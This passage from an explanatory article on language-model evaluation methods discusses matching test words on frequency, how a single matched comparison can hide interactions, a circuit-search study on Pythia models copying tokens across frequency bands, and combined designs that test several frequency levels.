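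Some of the decline comes from the sentences themselves. Three native English speakers judged 720 sentence pairs, including some from eight tests on which the models had declined. In those eight tests, the speakers couldn't decide on 16% of the common pairs and 33% of the very rare ones, often because they didn't know the words. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' decline on the yes/no question shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

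A few tests also lacked enough suitable rare words. In one test of verbs that can follow "there", the grammatical sentences at the very rare level had no key words within the intended frequency range.

### What a single matched comparison can hide

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether passives or agreement across a relative clause are easier for models, and matches the two tests on word frequency. When scored by sentence probability, models do better on the passive test with common words (79.9% to 65.5%) but better on the agreement test with very rare words (74.6% to 65.8%), even though both comparisons are well matched. Mixing the two frequency levels equally in each test would put the passive test 2.8 points ahead and hide the reversal.

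Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the difference between the tests depends on frequency. Matching makes two groups of words equally common, but it reveals an interaction only if the researcher also reports results at several frequency levels.

A difference between frequency levels can still be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits, small sets of internal connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the tokens came from four frequency bands. The circuits contained different connections for different bands and were larger for rare tokens, which might suggest that models copy rare and common tokens in different ways.

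But connections found with one band usually helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within a single band also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method picks among several equivalent sets of connections. A claim that a model treats rare words differently should therefore rest on tests across frequency bands, not just on differences between circuits.

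### Does matching remove too much?

These cases support the objection that matching on frequency removes a real difference when frequency is part of how that difference arises. Suppose causality is 40 points higher for relations about countries than for relations about stars, but only 10 points higher among pairs that occur together equally often. Matching has removed the 30 points that frequency explains, even though they reflect a real difference in how linearly the model represents the two kinds of relations.

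Whether that is a problem depends on the claim. The 40-point difference is the relevant result for the claim that country relations are more linear in this model. Only the 10 points support the claim that something about countries makes their relations linear regardless of how often the text mentions them.

The objection also applies to the words that remain after matching. To match country-capital pairs with star-constellation pairs that occur together about 21 times, a researcher would have to discard nearly every well-known country. In *FreqBLiMP*, matching token counts kept only about a third of the sentence pairs. The very rare sentences that remained were probably those that tokenizers split the least, and therefore atypical.

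Defenders of matching can reply that discarded words show a limit of the data that statistical adjustment can't remove. To measure the effect of discarding them, the researcher can calculate the unmatched result twice, once with all the target words and once with only those that have a match, using the original controls both times. Any difference between these two results comes from the loss of targets, and the rest of the change after matching comes from the new controls.

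A researcher can answer more of the objection by combining both designs. For the emotion nouns, they could choose targets near Zipf values of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, match controls to them within each level, and train a separate probe at each. Frequency then can't explain a probe's success at any level, and comparing the levels shows whether the model separates emotion nouns from the controls better when they appear more often in its training data. This design needs many words, because with 120 test words per level and accuracy around 75%, two levels have to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
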